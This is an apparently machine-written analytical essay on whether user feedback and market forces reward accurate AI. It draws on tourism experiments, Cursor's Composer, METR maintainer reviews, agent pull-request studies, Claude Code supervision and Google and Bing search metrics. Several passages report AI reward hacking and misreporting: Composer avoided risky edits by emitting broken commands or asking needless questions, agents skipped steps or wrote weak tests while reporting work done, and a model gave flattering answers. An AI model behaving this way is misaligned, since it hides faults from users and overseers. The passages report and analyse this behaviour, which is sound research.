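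Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026), in *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, showed 1,004 Spanish students a ChatGPT plan for three days in Barcelona. One group also learned that a recommended restaurant didn't exist, that two places grouped together weren't close and that a suggested route was a bad idea. This group rated the plan's accuracy at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the other group. The errors made people less willing to follow the plan by lowering their trust, but had no significant direct effect on their willingness.

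In a second experiment, 241 students read messages from a friend who had followed ChatGPT's plan. Those whose friend had a good trip rated their willingness to follow the plan at 4.9 out of 7. Those whose friend had found the restaurant closed and the transport directions wrong rated it at 3.3. Rejón-Guardia and colleagues conclude that people punish an error more when they can see the harm. They call the interaction between the outcome and the visibility of the error significant, but at p = 0.183 it isn't by the usual standard. The experiment shows that people react to a bad outcome, but not that they can tell whether the AI or bad luck caused it. If they can't, they will also punish some accurate advice. The students were also stating their intentions about an imaginary trip, which may not match what they would do.

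### Do people stop using it?

None of these studies tracked people's use over months, so the evidence on whether errors drive users away is indirect. Most of it suggests that people keep using AI. In Ryser's survey, 79% of respondents used chatbots at least weekly and 82% of users knew about hallucinations, so at least 63% of users both knew about hallucinations and used a chatbot at least weekly. Most of the programmers surveyed about next-edit tools had seen insecure suggestions and were still using the tools. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which over half of employees said they had made mistakes at work by relying on AI too much, and 66% relied on its output without checking it.

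Surveys like these tend to miss people who stopped using ChatGPT after a bad answer, so the respondents are probably more tolerant of errors than everyone who ever tried it. The total number of users can also grow while people are leaving, as long as more new users join.

Switching after a public failure is even harder to measure. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days, so users had little time to leave, and the withdrawal may have reassured those who stayed. Separating these effects would require records of which products, including rivals, the same people used before and after the failure.

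Continuing to use an AI after seeing it fail can also be reasonable. If a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes thirty, the AI is worth using when it is right more than 75% of the time. A model that is 90% accurate saves six minutes per question on average, and one that is 95% accurate saves eight. Someone who compares the first model with having no AI will keep it, even though they would be better off switching to the second. The company can infer from continued use that its model is better than nothing, which is a much easier test than being better than a rival.

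### Fewer errors or fewer noticeable errors

Suppose instead that users move to a rival as soon as they notice an error. In the terms of the approval formula, they notice an error in a share (1 − a)d of a model's answers. If users go back and forth between two services this way, each service's long-run share of users is inversely proportional to its rate of noticed errors.

If users detect errors equally well on both services, the 95% accurate model again ends up with twice as many users as the 90% accurate one. But if the less accurate model writes more persuasively, users might notice only 20% of its errors, compared with 90% of the more accurate model's. They would then notice an error in 2% of the less accurate model's answers and 4.5% of the more accurate model's. The less accurate model would end up with about 69% of the users while making twice as many mistakes.

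If people switch services only because of errors, how sharply they react doesn't change these shares. If only half of the people who notice an error leave, the market takes twice as long to settle but reaches the same shares. When people also switch for reasons like price, a sharper reaction does change the shares, because errors count for more relative to those other reasons. This increases the reward for accuracy if users can see most errors on both services, or for hiding errors if one company hides them better.

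As with training on approval, a company keeps the same customers whether it fixes an error they would notice or disguises it, at least until the truth comes out. The more customers it would lose over the error, the more it gains from either choice, and it will tend to choose the easier one. Strict users therefore improve accuracy only where errors are harder to disguise than to fix. That is probably true of a program that crashes, but probably not of an explanation of a legal clause.

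Dietvorst's experiments are a further problem for the optimists, because people left the more accurate forecaster for a less accurate one after seeing its mistakes, and judged their own mistakes more kindly. A user who sees one AI make an error and switches to an unfamiliar one is similarly comparing a model whose faults they know with one whose faults they haven't seen. They can correct the choice after enough time with both, but if new models appear every few months, they may never spend that long with either.

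An AI company and outside researchers could test this. Specialists would check a large sample of real answers for errors. The researchers would then tell a random half of the affected users about the error and follow both halves for six months, recording what else they used. The notices should come from the researchers, since an honest admission by the company might win trust. If informed users moved to more accurate rivals and uninformed users stayed, companies would lose customers over errors that users notice, and the market would reward accuracy in those cases. If informed users used all AI less, errors would hurt the whole industry without favouring the more accurate company. If both halves carried on as before, the optimists' third premise would be wrong even for errors that users know about.

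## Does feedback improve when an AI agent's results can be seen?

Users can only lower their rating for an error they notice. AI agents should make errors easier to notice because they are models that act through tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages, and so leave results that people can inspect. Someone who asks a chatbot how to rebook a flight has to judge the advice, but if an agent rebooks the flight, they can check the ticket.

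Long tasks could also make the better of two agents easier to recognise, because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. Suppose one agent gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and a single mistake ruins the result. On a 50-step task, the first agent succeeds 61% of the time and the second 36%, so a one-point gap in accuracy per step becomes a 24-point gap in success. Even raters with a d − f of only 0.1 would approve of the first agent 2.4 points more often, compared with 0.1 points if they rated single steps.

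Seeing an agent's results improves feedback only if the mistakes show up in the part the user looks at. An agent can skip a step and report the job as done, write tests too weak to catch errors in its own code, or change something the user never mentioned, such as a setting that another program depends on. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article promoting its Claude Fable 5 model, the coding company Cognition recalls an earlier Claude model that technically finished a database migration but introduced subtle bugs. An engineer who checked only that the data had arrived would probably have approved the migration.

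### Training Composer on live users

Cursor's Composer is the best-documented case of a company training an agent on its users' reactions. Cursor had mostly trained it in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues say that users are harder to simulate than the computer. So Cursor also trains it on real users' reactions, and runs its own tests on each new version to catch serious regressions before release. Each cycle takes five hours, which matters because training on reactions to an older version is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

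In Cursor's A/B test, more of the new version's edits stayed in the code and users complained less, but it was also 10.3% faster. Some users may have complained less because they waited less. Both measures are also close to the signals that Cursor trains on, so they can't show whether the code became more correct or only more acceptable to users.

Composer's two forms of reward hacking follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit the user keeps earns 1 point, an edit they reject costs 1 point, and the chance of success is q. The expected reward for trying is

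q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

which is negative when q is below one half. Cursor was discarding examples with broken tool commands, so a broken command effectively earned zero, and on hard tasks zero was better than trying. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. In this example they would then cost 1 point, and trying would always be at least as good.

Needless questions also earned zero, but were harder to fix because asking is sometimes right. The old reward never made asking worse than a risky edit, however often Composer asked, and without a change the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Jackson and colleagues say only that they changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. In the example, deducting 0.4 points for a question would make the model ask only when its chance of success was below 30%.

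Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose cheating, so that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". Their examples give this limited support. Cursor noticed the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and Jackson and colleagues don't say that user complaints exposed either problem. Both hacks also got in the way of the user's work, whereas a hack that makes unfinished work look finished, such as a test that can't fail, would leave users satisfied and might not change anything that Cursor monitors. Their argument also depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, which is the point in dispute.

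Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to change as agents work for longer. Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but future agents may return to the user only every few hours. They think this feedback will be rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome. The 50-step example supports their view when feedback is used to compare two versions of an agent. Using it for training is harder, because the developer can't tell from a rejected result which of the 50 steps went wrong.

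### Customers who see the outcome and customers who don't

Kongsilp directly tested whether it matters if the user can see the outcome. He gave very small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, 30 tasks a day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The judge knew the true outcome in some runs, and in others was a separate small model that read only the user's request and reaction. The users were simulated.

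The first set of tasks took place in a simulated online shop, where a customer might ask for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60. The simulated customer knew whether the purchase was right. When the model was trained on true outcomes, its score on new tasks rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there.

Learning from reactions was less reliable, partly because customers were polite. Some thanked the model for trying but bought nothing. An early version of the judge counted this as success, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%. Four of the five models trained with it scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes.

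Those four models had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although few of their lessons were wrong. The judge had accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when it knew the true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few accepted attempts caused the decline. If it did, agents that work for hours at a time would have a similar problem, because their feedback is clearer but rarer. A company with many users would have far more feedback, though.

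The gains in the shop were also narrower than they look from the scores, because the model had mostly learned to finish the purchase. Before training, it bought something on 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something on 99%. The match between purchase and request hardly changed, scoring 67 out of 100 before training and 63 after.

The other set of tasks was customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The simulated customer saw the conversation but not the database where the agent made its changes. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it even though it hadn't completed the task. Of the conversations the judge accepted, 80% were failures like this one. The table shows the share of test tasks the larger model completed before and after 30 days of training.

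| Training signal | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) | Accepted conversations that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 100% |
| Customer's reaction | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 20% |

The two signals differ clearly only in the airline column. The models trained on true outcomes also got worse at telecom, so bad feedback can't explain all the losses. There was no untrained model to compare with over the 30 days, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

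The reactions were unreliable even before any training. The judge read the endings of 292 conversations and found clear approval in 34, but the agent had failed the task in 20 of those. In retail, customers clearly approved after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. If we count everything else as disapproval, d − f is 0.44. In the airline tasks, they approved after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so d − f is −0.24, and feedback would favour the worse agent. This is probably because the right response to some airline requests is to refuse them, and customers rarely thank an agent for refusing. But these percentages come from very few approvals.

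The simulation may make the problem look worse than it is. A real customer would eventually find out that the airline hadn't cancelled their flight, and would probably complain. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, because actions don't have the politeness problem. The shop results, on the other hand, are probably too favourable, because he wrote the customers himself and his instructions for the final judge included an example almost identical to the mistake the judge was meant to avoid.

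### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers would accept

People often judge a coding agent's work by whether it passes tests. METR has checked how well this matches the judgment of a project's maintainers, who usually review proposed changes before merging them into the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a manual review that looked for five kinds of fault, including incorrect behaviour, inadequate tests and missing documentation. METR reports that the agent's code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed the review.

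That trial covered only 18 tasks and one model, so METR (2026) ran a larger one. Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so even expert reviewers often disagree with an earlier decision to merge.

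METR adjusted for this by dividing each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%. After the adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some rejections were about style or project conventions, but others were for changes that didn't solve the problem or that broke other code. The maintainers therefore caught some errors that the tests missed, which supports the optimists.

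METR's figures also give a rough idea of how good the maintainers were as raters. For 27 problems, they reviewed changes that had failed the automatic tests, and found an acceptable one for only one problem. That suggests a d of about 96%. If the 47 merged human changes were all correct, f was about 32%, making d − f about 0.64. For the dermatology doctors who judged an AI's sources, d − f was only about 0.39. The comparison is very rough, partly because the maintainers' d comes from so few cases.

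The agents had only one attempt at each task, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the trial was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. METR also found signs that test scores were improving faster than maintainers' acceptance, but the effect disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at release.

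Developers can also collect maintainers' judgments before release. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that Cognition, which makes the Devin agent, built with more than 20 open-source maintainers. A solution passes only if it has no faults that would lead a maintainer to block the change. Cognition says the benchmark wrongly passes bad solutions 81% less often than an earlier one, SWE-Bench Pro. A company that trains on such judgments depends less on its users to notice the same faults.

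### What happens to agents' changes in real projects

Maintainers merge most of the changes agents propose. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and merged most of those without revision. In a larger sample, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 76.8% of 31,268 closed pull requests from agents and 82.8% of 6,135 from people.

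An agent's code may be merged without anyone examining it, in which case the merge is not a rating of the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review.

Rejections are hard to interpret too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found that 35.7% had visible technical failures, such as failing tests. Another 31.2% were rejected for unrelated reasons, such as duplicating someone else's work, and the rest had no recorded reason. So between 36% and 69% of these rejections reflected a fault in the agent's work, depending on how many of the unexplained ones did. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covered 600 rejections, found that in most cases the reviewers had abandoned the request.

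Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for follow-up changes that fixed errors in earlier ones. They used file overlap to find possible fixes and an AI model, checked against human judgments, to confirm them. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests had received a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came in the first week.

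These rates are low, but they count only errors that someone found and fixed within a month. At the time of merging, the agent changes that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as those that didn't. Within a project, only the number of commits (saved steps) in the pull request helped predict a later fix. The agent that made the original change also wrote the fix in 69.6% of cases. The company that makes an agent could match these fixes to the original changes in its own records, without asking anyone for a rating.

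Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to 13 months. Their results are a warning for developers who train on whether code stays in a project, as Cursor does. The table lists these results alongside the other comparisons between agents and people.

| Measure | Agents | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed pull requests that maintainers merged | 76.8% | 82.8% | *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* |
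| Merged pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Lines that nobody had changed by the end of the study | 75.8% | 65.6% | Xia and Miller |
| Lines that a bug fix had changed within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Xia and Miller |

The agents' code looks better than people's when judged by how many lines survived, partly because the agents' lines were newer on average. After Xia and Miller adjusted for such differences, there was no clear gap in how quickly people changed the two kinds of code. But agents' lines received corrective changes at a 49% higher rate. An automatic scanner also found more security weaknesses in agents' changes, and 51% more serious ones per line of code. Reverts, which undo a change completely, looked more common for agents, but there were too few to be sure (an estimated 1.42 times the human rate, confidence interval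 0.57 to 3.54).

The finding about corrective changes is less certain than the one about overall survival. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* repeated Xia and Miller's design on different data and also found no overall difference in survival, but whether agents' code needed more correction depended on how the researchers classified the reason for each change. Keyword sorting agreed poorly with human labels (0.38, where 1 is perfect), while AI classifiers scored about 0.7, as high as the agreement between two people. Xia and Miller used keywords and other rules, with an AI model for unclear cases, and their method agreed closely with one author's labels on 100 changes.

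Review seems to make a difference. In Xia and Miller's data, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes that a project merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code relative to people's. Projects that review more of their changes may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that review caused the difference, but it fits METR's finding that maintainers catch problems that tests miss.

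### How people supervise an agent while it works

People also give feedback during the work, by approving an agent's steps or stopping it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission by default before it runs commands or edits files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

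Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that the experienced users had stopped checking every step and started watching for problems. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and their work may be harder.

Approvals carry little information if people give them without checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports an approval rate of 93%. Someone who approves everything, whether by hand or automatically, has a d and an f of zero. A developer who counted these approvals as positive ratings would mostly be measuring habit.

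Interruptions give the developer more information because they point to a moment in the work, which could help identify the step that went wrong. But only 32% of interruptions were to add missing technical context or a correction, and in some of those the user must have left something out. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. At least 19% had nothing to do with a fault, because the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Claude itself classified the interruptions.

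Interruptions also depend on who is using the agent. Experienced users interrupt more often, so a version that attracts more of them will have more interruptions even if it makes no more mistakes. To compare versions by interruptions, a company would have to assign them to users at random, as Cursor does in its A/B tests. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer interventions went with better results in this case, though the staff may also have learned to give better instructions.

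People supervise agents less on complex work, where hidden faults are probably most common. Anthropic also studied other companies' agents that run on its models, and found that people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, so users could still undo most mistakes if they noticed them.

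A company could test whether visible results improve feedback by giving half of its users an agent and the other half a chatbot that only gives advice, both for the same jobs. Specialists who didn't know the users' ratings would check the agent's full record and finished work for skipped steps, weak tests and unwanted side effects, and the chatbot's advice for errors. Users would rate the help at handover and again a month later. If d − f were much higher for the agent, including for faults that weren't obvious in the result, agents would draw better feedback than chatbots. If it were higher only for obvious faults, training on users' ratings would remove those and leave the hidden ones. If the agent's ratings became reliable only after a month, developers would have to wait and train on the later ratings.

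## Did web search reward accurate results?

Search engines have been learning from their users' behaviour for about two decades, far longer than any AI agent has. People use them for questions they can't answer themselves, and search companies have run thousands of experiments to find out what clicks mean. If everyday use rewards accuracy, we should see signs of it in web search.

### What a click measures

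People click on a search result after reading only its title and a short extract, so a click shows that the page looked promising, not that it was good. Clicks also depend on where the result appears. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) tracked people's eyes as they searched, compared their clicks with other people's judgments of how relevant the results were, and found that clicks are informative but biased.

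Part of the bias comes from position, because people look at the top results first and may never reach the lower ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of searchers look at the top result and 45% look at the third. If 30% of those who see the top result like it and click, it gets clicks from 27% of searchers. If 50% of those who see the third result like it and click, it gets clicks from 22.5%, so the worse result gets more clicks. An engineer who knew how many people had looked at each result could correct for this.

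Trust in the search engine is harder to correct for, since people click on the top result partly because it is at the top. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2007), described in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, college students each did ten search tasks with Google results. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. The students strongly favoured the higher links even when the extracts were less relevant. They looked more carefully when the results were worse but still succeeded less often. *An engine not a camera* (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange people's real Google and Bing results outside the laboratory, and found that this significantly changed what they clicked on.

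Clicks are more useful as comparisons. If someone skips the first two results and clicks on the third, they probably saw all three and preferred the third. Joachims and colleagues found that preferences inferred this way matched the judges' views on relevance reasonably well on average, even when people reworded their search several times, but nobody checked whether the pages were true.

### Comparing two rankings in one list

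Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008), in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, tested whether clicks can show which of two rankings is better. They deliberately made the search rankings on arXiv.org, an archive of scientific papers, worse, so they knew in advance which ranking should come out better. For example, they swapped results near the top with ones further down.

The researchers first tried an ordinary A/B test. *Evaluating Search Engine Relevance With Click-Based Metrics*, a longer account of the work, reports that none of eight measures, including the number of clicks, reliably reflected quality with the amount of data available.

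Then they tried interleaving, which mixes the two rankings into one list. One version works like two captains picking teams:

1. The search engine runs the user's query through both rankings, A and B.
2. A coin toss decides which ranking picks first, and it puts its best result at the top of the list.
3. The other ranking adds its best result that isn't already in the list.
4. The engine tosses the coin again and repeats the process until the page is full, keeping a record of which ranking supplied each result.
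5. Each click counts for the ranking that supplied the result, and the ranking with more clicks wins the search.
6. Over many searches, the better ranking should win more than half of those that aren't ties.

Suppose A's order is P, Q, R and B's is Q, S, P. B wins the toss and picks Q, and A picks P. A wins the next toss and picks R, because Q is already in the list, and B picks S. The user sees Q, P, R, S. If they click only on P, A wins the comparison, even though P was second on the page.

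The coin toss gives both rankings the same chance of the top spot, so position no longer favours either. The same person also judges both, so it doesn't matter that some people click far more than others. Interleaving correctly identified the better ranking in the arXiv experiments. Greg Linden's *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008) reports the researchers' main explanation, that choosing between two rankings is an easier task for the searcher.

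Asking chatbot users to choose between two answers has the same advantage. But interleaving removes only the bias that comes from where a result appears. A ranking that contains more pages with misleading titles will still get more clicks in a mixed list and win the test.

### When worse results raise the numbers

A bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once gave the users in an experiment very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the ads looked better next to the bad results. Two of the company's main long-term goals at the time were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

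Kohavi and colleagues worked out what had gone wrong by splitting the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session).

A session is a burst of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Someone who starts 20 sessions a month with two queries in each makes 40 queries. If bad results raise this to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 44. It falls below 40 only if the person starts fewer than about 18 sessions a month, and that drop may never show up in a short experiment.

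A company can't judge an experiment by the number of users, because it decides how many people to put in each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a low number can mean that people found the answer quickly or gave up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its measure of success, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. OpenAI gives the same reason for tracking whether people return to ChatGPT.

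Sessions per user barely change, however. Kohavi's *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* reports that the typical effect of a Bing experiment is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A 2% improvement would be so unusual that Kohavi would look for a mistake in the data. If the standard deviation of sessions per user is about equal to the mean, detecting a 0.25% change takes about 2.5 million users in each group. So Bing had a measure that was hard to game, but few changes to its search results were big enough to affect it.

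Even click counts can be misleading. Microsoft once added code that slightly slowed down the page after each click. It recorded more clicks because the delay gave browsers more time to report them, not because people were clicking more. Microsoft runs these experiments because its staff are poor at guessing what will work. Only a third of the ideas it tested improved the measure they were meant to improve.

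### Clicks and paid raters at Google

The best account of how Google uses clicks comes from *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case over its search business. Pandu Nayak, who led Google's search quality team, testified in October 2023, and The Capitol Forum (2023) published the transcript.

Google uses clicks in several of its ranking systems. One of them, Navboost, measures how often people click on a page for a particular query, using the latest 13 months of data, according to notes of a call with Google that the U.S. Department of Justice filed as evidence. Another basic signal is how long people stay on a page before going back to the results. This should be better evidence than the click, because by then they have seen the page. For most signals, Google statistically combines the content of pages, users' clicks and scores from paid raters, according to notes on another call. The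 AI ranking model RankEmbed BERT also learns from both clicks and raters. It uses 70 days of search logs, according to the court's later decision on remedies, as quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2025).

The paid raters also supply Google's most important measure of search quality, the information satisfaction (IS) score, which runs from 0 to 100. About 16,000 raters around the world judge how well results match a sample of queries. They have to study a public 160-page guideline and pass a test on it. Under the guideline, they should consider whether a page is relevant and its source reliable. Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from Google's results would lower the score by about half a point.

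Google had more live traffic than it needed, so Nayak's lawyer asked him why it also paid raters. He answered that live experiments are helpful but can be "extremely misleading", particularly about the quality of pages. He said, for example, that people want to click on sensational headlines, so a company that followed its live experiments would promote clickbait.

Click data is incomplete as well as biased. Google narrows hundreds of billions of indexed pages to about ten for each search, and a better page left out of those ten gets no clicks. Older pages have had more time to collect clicks than new ones, so a ranking based on clicks tends to become outdated. Rare queries get few clicks or none, so Google has to rely on understanding the language of the query and the page. Chatbot ratings are incomplete in a similar way, since a thumbs-down doesn't identify the better answer the model could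 have written.

More data doesn't help much beyond a certain point. In 2017, Google cut the data that Navboost used by about a third and found no meaningful change in search quality.

### Do clicks favour reliable pages?

A page can be highly relevant to a search and still be wrong. Someone who searches "do copper bracelets cure arthritis" may click on a shop's page that says they do, read all of it and leave satisfied. By every measure in the log, the visit would be a success.

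Nayak gave the only direct evidence found here on whether clicks favour reliable pages. He said that page quality, Google's measure of reliability, is "a little anticorrelated with clicks". When Google slightly improved page quality, its live experiments tended to come out worse. He partly blamed clickbait, because people may still look for a sensational page after Google moves it down, which looks like a loss in the experiment. He also said he thought page quality was good for the company in the long term.

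His evidence has clear limits. He gave no figures, and he was talking about small changes to a system that already filtered out most spam. He was also testifying for Google, which had a reason to play down the value of clicks because the government argued that its huge store of click data kept rivals from catching up. Still, he had led the team for years, and his account fits Google's decision to give 16,000 people a 160-page guideline, an expense it could have avoided if clicks rewarded reliable pages.

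Page quality is an imperfect guide to accuracy, because a reliable source can publish a mistake and an obscure blog can be right. Raters judge the source because they can't check every claim on every page, and a site's reputation covers thousands of pages at once. According to Search Engine Roundtable, most of Google's quality signal comes from the web page itself. Google therefore pushed its results towards accuracy using something other than its users' clicks.

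### Would users leave if the results got worse?

Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, found that a 2020 Google study showed the company would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. This counts against a reply the optimists could make even if they accept the earlier evidence, that clicks don't matter much if people leave a search engine that gets worse.

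Nayak took a more positive view of what seems to be the same research. Google studied whether better IS scores made people search more and found a linear relationship. He called it remarkable that people who didn't know Google had changed anything "subliminally notice that search got better" and use it more. The public record redacts the size of the effect for a one-point drop, which is roughly equivalent to losing two Wikipedias. Google's analysts warned that the relationship might not hold for changes larger than those they had tested.

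Both readings can be right. When results get worse, people may search a little less but click on more ads, as Bing's users did, so usage falls and revenue doesn't. Nayak's finding is still some of the best evidence for the optimists, because it shows that people respond to quality they couldn't describe. But the IS score combines relevance with reliability. If people came back because the results were more relevant, we can't infer from the study whether they would come back for more accurate ones.

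Google's users may also have stayed because they knew little about the alternatives. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment with US desktop search users. They asked some Google users to choose between search engines, paid others to try Bing, and changed the default to Bing for a third group.

- Making people choose raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points, so the trouble of switching wasn't what kept most people with Google.
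- People whom the researchers paid to try Bing came away with a better opinion of it, and many preferred to keep using it.
- Many people whose default changed to Bing never changed it back, which suggests that they weren't paying much attention.

The researchers estimate that correcting people's beliefs and removing these obstacles would raise Bing's share by 15 points. In a summary for ProMarket, they say that Google is better than Bing, but that people overestimate the difference. That difference may have been particularly small for the people in this experiment. Slides from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) quote an August 2020 Google document that says "On Desktop, Google is comparable to Bing". Google's raters used only mobile results in their experiments, which the government argued made Bing look worse than it was.

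Google, the better product, won in web search, as the optimists would expect. But its lead in users was much bigger than its lead in quality, and people corrected their view of its rival only after being paid to use it. If another company had overtaken Google on accuracy, users might have taken a long time to find out. Allcott and colleagues also estimate that sharing Google's click and query data with Microsoft might have only a limited effect on market shares, which fits Nayak's account of diminishing returns.

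### From ten links to one answer

AI answers change what a company can learn from its users. Someone using a search engine sees about ten results and may notice that two of them disagree, but someone reading a single AI answer has nothing to compare it with unless they open its sources.

Very few users click the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Google showed an AI summary, typically 67 words long, on 18% of their 68,879 searches.

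| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries don't account for all of the difference between the columns. Google showed them mostly for longer searches and questions, which people may be more likely to finish without a click anyway. Pew also recorded only the first three sources in each summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three. It collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so some people may have seen a different text. Neither problem could have caused Pew to miss many clicks on sources. People's habits may have changed since early 2025, when the figures were collected.

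The 26% who stopped browsing may have found what they came for or believed something false. Search engines have always had this problem with people who leave without clicking, but with AI answers it is now the normal case. Most of the signals Google used to learn from, such as which page people chose and how long they stayed there, disappear when people don't open a page. The remaining signal is whether they search again, which reveals an error only if they noticed it. In Yazan's experiment, even people who had a search button beside the chatbot's answer often didn't use it.

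Chatbot ratings have an advantage over clicks because people rate an answer after reading it, so chatbots can't have clickbait in quite the same sense. But an answer could still get good ratings, whether or not it's correct, by sounding confident and agreeing with the user, as in OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

AI companies can copy Google's remedy and pay raters to follow written guidelines, but the work is harder for AI answers than for web pages. A rater who trusts a medical site can trust most of its pages, but has to check each claim a chatbot makes because it writes a new answer each time. Google's record is still encouraging, because the company kept paying for a measure of reliability even though the measure did poorly in its own live experiments and the court found that Google could have let quality slip without losing revenue. It is less certain that every AI company would do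 the same under heavier competition.

Google already has most of what it would need to test whether its users reward accuracy. It could take factual questions with settled answers, on subjects where a mistake does no harm, and have specialists mark which pages and AI summaries are right. It would then randomly vary whether an accurate or inaccurate page appears higher, among pages that raters consider equally relevant, and whether users see an accurate or inaccurate summary. Then it would compare clicks, time on the page, repeat searches for the same question and sessions per user over the next few months. If people who saw accurate results clicked no more but came back more often, return visits would be a useful signal of accuracy and clicks would not. If neither changed, web search would have become more accurate only because of Google's raters and engineers, and AI companies couldn't expect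 user behavior to make their answers more accurate.

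## Do business buyers choose models on tested accuracy?

Google measured its search results against paid raters' judgments because clicks could mislead it. A company buying an AI model can often do something similar by testing models on its own past cases, where it already knows the answers. If most business buyers did this, the optimists' argument wouldn't depend on users noticing errors, because the tests would find them and the more accurate model would usually win the contract.

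### Testing two models on old invoices

Suppose a company wants an AI model to read suppliers' invoices and copy out the supplier, invoice number, date, tax and total. Its accounts staff have done this by hand for years, so it could test the candidates in four steps:

1. Staff pick 200 past invoices, including faint scans, foreign currencies and a few with a missing number, to see whether a model makes one up. They recheck the recorded answers, because ledgers contain mistakes too.
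2. Both models read the same invoices with the same instructions, and a script compares each field with the record.
3. In a one-month pilot, the better model reads new invoices while staff still enter them by hand, without seeing its answers.
4. After launch, someone enters 50 random invoices by hand each week and compares them with the model's version. Counting the corrections that staff happen to make would miss every error they don't notice.

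The table shows invented results for the second step.

| Result on 200 invoices | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Every field right | 190 | 180 |
| A field left blank for a person to fill in | 2 | 16 |
| A field wrong | 8 | 4 |
| Cost, at $2 per blank and $50 per error | $404 | $232 |

Suppose model A is 95% accurate and model B is 90% accurate, like the two models in the approval example. Both get the same eight invoices wrong, A alone gets another two wrong, and B alone gets another 12 wrong. A is then right on 12 of the 14 invoices that only one model gets right. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.3% of the time.

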